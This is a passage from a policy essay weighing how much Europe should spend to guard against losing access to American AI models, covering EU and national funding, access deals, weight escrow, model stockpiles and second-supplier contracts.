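This is roughly what Mistral is spending on research and development in 2026. Mensch estimates that the gigawatt he wants would cost around $50 billion over five years, or roughly €9 billion a year. On the same assumptions, the chance of a cut-off would have to be 18 per cent a year to justify that spending as insurance.

All of these inputs are guesses, and the chance of a cut-off is the least certain. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent a year should be willing to pay up to €5 billion, while someone who expects only delays and restricted access to a few security models should pay very little.

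Taxpayers would not have to cover the whole cost, because a European developer would also have revenue from customers. If Mensch is right that a gigawatt would bring in about $20 billion a year, private investors should be willing to fund it, and Europe would be protected against losing access to foreign models without public spending. If investors doubt that forecast and hold back, governments will have to decide how much of the shortfall to cover.

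How much a European model would help depends on how long a cut-off lasts. The June controls lasted 18 days, and the company in Augsburg would need two months to change models, so it would still be testing ML4 when the American models came back. In the first months of a longer cut-off, the Chinese weights already on European servers would be nearly as good as a new European model. By the third year they would be far behind, and a European developer still releasing new models would be very valuable. Public support for a developer would therefore help mainly in a long cut-off, which is the least likely kind.

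Even then, having a European laboratory might not protect Europe. If Washington withheld models from Europe for years, it might withhold Nvidia's chips too, and Mistral would have to train on the chips it already owned. A government that funds a European laboratory but not a stock of chips would have much less protection in that case.

There are two reasons to spend more than the formula suggests. The first is that a decent European model would make an American ban less likely, because a ban achieves little if Europeans can switch to something nearly as good. Foreign competition helped to end American controls on encryption for the same reason. The formula misses this effect because it treats the chance of a cut-off as fixed.

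The second is that people reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster. Slower programming costs money, but an attack that shuts down hospitals or a power grid could kill people, and governments don't set budgets for preventing such attacks by the average loss. This is a good argument for a European model that can find and fix software flaws, but it justifies much less spending than a model for every office worker would need. ML4 is also already fairly good at finding and fixing flaws.

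The future of the AI market also affects how much Europe needs its own models and how much they would cost. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, depending on whether models become interchangeable and whether building one takes enormous capital. In "Generic AI", training becomes cheap and many companies catch up with the frontier. A cut-off would then hardly matter, because Europe could easily make or buy a replacement. In "Big AI", each generation needs more compute, data and capital than the last, so a cut-off would do serious harm, but a replacement would also cost more every year.

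His other two cases are better for Europe than "Big AI". In "Brent Crude AI", only giant companies can produce models, but the models are as interchangeable as oil, so a buyer can replace one supplier as long as another still sells. In "Specialized Frontiers", different companies lead in different fields. A European firm might then have the best model for factory robots, and American manufacturers would need access too.

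### What governments have decided

The EU has put much more money into compute than into any particular model. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 von der Leyen presented a plan to mobilise about $206 billion (€200 billion) for AI, including the €20 billion for gigafactories. Three quarters of the total consisted of private companies' pledges. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 proposals for gigafactories in 16 member states. Under the rules it proposed the following month, the EU would pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment and member states at least as much. Private investors, who will want paying customers, would have to find about two thirds.

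The Commission has since published its technology sovereignty package, which covers chips, cloud services, AI infrastructure and open-source software. Its Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple the EU's computing capacity and increase demand for European cloud services, according to a researcher quoted by Soares and Jahangir. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told them that the EU now takes digital sovereignty more seriously than ever but has not effectively reduced its dependence.

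European programmes to build the models themselves are small. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, began work in February 2025 on open models for European languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, which Mistral spends on research and development in two weeks. In October 2025 the Commission promised a "Frontier AI Initiative" to bring Europe's leading developers together. The initiative is part of a strategy that includes about €1 billion for the use of AI in industry and public services.

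The European Commission's newer plans follow von der Leyen's preference for adoption. *State of the Union 2026* (2026) announced initiatives for health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, fields in which the Commission thinks Europe has the data. It also includes a plan to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss the pace of development, but no programme for a European frontier model.

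France has done more for Mistral as a customer and investor. In February 2025, the employment agency France Travail agreed to work with the company. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military and several research bodies access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry does not seem to have published the contract's value.

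Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, is also a partner in a planned AI campus near Paris, with Mistral, Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX. *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*, a commentator's essay, puts the investment at around €8.5 billion, with the campus due to open by 2028 and reach 1.4 gigawatts by 2030. Mensch estimates that this much capacity would cost about $70 billion over five years, so the planned investment would cover roughly a seventh of it. An Emirati investor and an American chip supplier are odd partners for a project meant to make Europe independent, though a campus on French soil is at least subject to French law.

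Public contracts may help Mistral more than grants. Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a post by a company that sells coding tools, recommends funding Mistral "like infrastructure, not like a startup", and notes that Mistral has already borrowed €722 million for data centres. A long contract with a ministry makes such loans easier to get because it secures part of Mistral's income. It also lets the ministry learn to use the model before it has to rely on it.

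Germany has been less consistent. At the November 2025 summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, the French and German governments announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring AI into public administration. They planned to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026. Gerke reported in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* that Germany pulled out in October 2026. Less than a month later, Merz told the digital summit that only leaders can be sovereign.

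The reason for the withdrawal is unclear. Governments drop framework agreements over price, procurement law or a change of plan as well as over quality, so the withdrawal doesn't show that German officials found Mistral's models too weak. Mistral lost the prospect of a large public customer in the EU's biggest economy, and the government missed a chance to prepare its offices for losing access to US and Chinese models.

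Merz's double strategy of using American models now and German ones later depends on someone building the German models. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a €125 million competition for teams that want to found new frontier laboratories in Europe. The competition might produce a good idea, but at Mensch's price the whole sum would pay for about five days of a gigawatt data centre.

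The government also wants to weaken EU data protection law so that developers can train models on personal data. Leisegang objects that this would mainly help the American and Chinese market leaders. He has a point, because the change would apply to all developers and give Mistral no advantage over OpenAI. On 19 November, digital minister Wildberger was still calling for Europe to catch up with the United States and China in the Euronews interview *Digitalminister Wildberger* (2026).

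### Access agreements, stockpiles and second suppliers

Europe can also make a cut-off less harmful without matching the American labs. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, Puel (2026) argues for a third way between total technological sovereignty, which he considers an illusion, and accepting life as a vassal.

Europe could seek a deal with Washington that guarantees access. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published by a group of AI experts the day before the June directive, made this idea popular. In the story, Europe loses access to frontier models and declines within five years. *Europe 2031* proposes helping American companies build data centres in Europe, with special zones and faster permits, in return for a promise of access.

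Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and foreign policy, has a more developed version of this argument. According to Caffarra's (2026) summary in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, he accepts that Europe has the data and industrial skill for AI in factories but lacks frontier models, and he wants European industry to integrate with the American laboratories that have them. The American side would then also lose something if it broke off relations.

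The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks this would only deepen Europe's dependence. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) objects less to the claim that Europe needs the latest models than to the idea that it should accept almost any terms to get them. She is right to doubt that data centres would give Europe much security, since the June order also cut off models hosted in Europe.

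Earlier agreements with Washington are not encouraging either. In August 2025 the EU said in a joint trade statement that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The statement gave the EU no right to American models, and the June directive did not exempt it. Britain signed a technology partnership with the United States in September 2025, but Washington suspended it three months later in a dispute over other trade issues. A president who believes a model endangers national security is unlikely to feel bound by a promise of access.

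An agreement could still be useful if it set out a procedure. Washington might promise 60 days' notice before it restricts a model already in use, or a licence for hospitals and cyber defenders that takes effect automatically. Sixty days would be just long enough for the company in Augsburg to change models. The United States would give up little under such terms, so it would have less reason to break them.

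A stronger guarantee would be a copy of the weights in Europe, held by a trusted third party and released if access stops. Software buyers already make such arrangements, called escrow, in case a supplier goes bankrupt. But American export law would still apply to the weights in Europe, so the US government would have to license their release in advance. Developers would also worry about theft. Anthropic seems very unlikely to agree to this for a model like Mythos.

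Europe can stockpile open-weight models without anyone's permission. Von der Leyen wants a European corporation to stockpile critical raw materials, and storing models is far cheaper. ML4 and Kimi K3 together take up less than two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But models, unlike cobalt, lose much of their value within a year or two, so someone has to keep adding and testing new ones.

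The chips to run them are the expensive part. Each copy of ML4 would need about eight of the JUPITER supercomputer's 24,000 chips, so JUPITER could run about 3,000 copies. If each copy served 100 developers, as in the Augsburg example, it could support 300,000 people, or about 3 per cent of the EU's IT specialists. That would be enough for hospitals, power companies and security teams in an emergency, but most businesses would have to find chips elsewhere.

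A public stockpile would also need staff who can run large models. *AI preparedness*, a list by the think tank CFG of measures meant to be useful in several AI futures, recommends that governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay. These experts would help even if no cut-off came, since they could also check the models that public offices buy.

Contracts that require a second supplier are the cheapest protection. IBM insisted on a second supplier when it chose Intel's processor for its personal computer, and in 1982 Intel agreed to let AMD make compatible chips. For AI, the second supplier should be in a different country from the first, because a US government order could cut off access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at the same time.

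EU law already partly covers this. Since January 2025, one law has required banks and insurers to have exit plans for the computer services that support their important functions. Since September 2025, the Data Act has made it easier for customers to change cloud providers. Neither law requires anyone to keep a European or open-weight model ready. KIberblick recommends that every team name a substitute it could run itself and keep its programs and tests independent of any one supplier. It also advises public buyers to leave product names out of tenders and to agree on a way out of the contract.

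For the machine builder in Augsburg, keeping a substitute ready might take two people one week every quarter, or 320 hours a year. At €60 an hour, that costs €19,200. If an unprepared company lost its AI tools for two months and its 200 developers became 10 per cent less productive, it would lose €320,000. The preparation is worthwhile if the chance of losing the tools in a given year is above 6 per cent. An American export ban alone may be less likely than that, but preparation also helps when a supplier has a long outage, doubles its price or retires the model.
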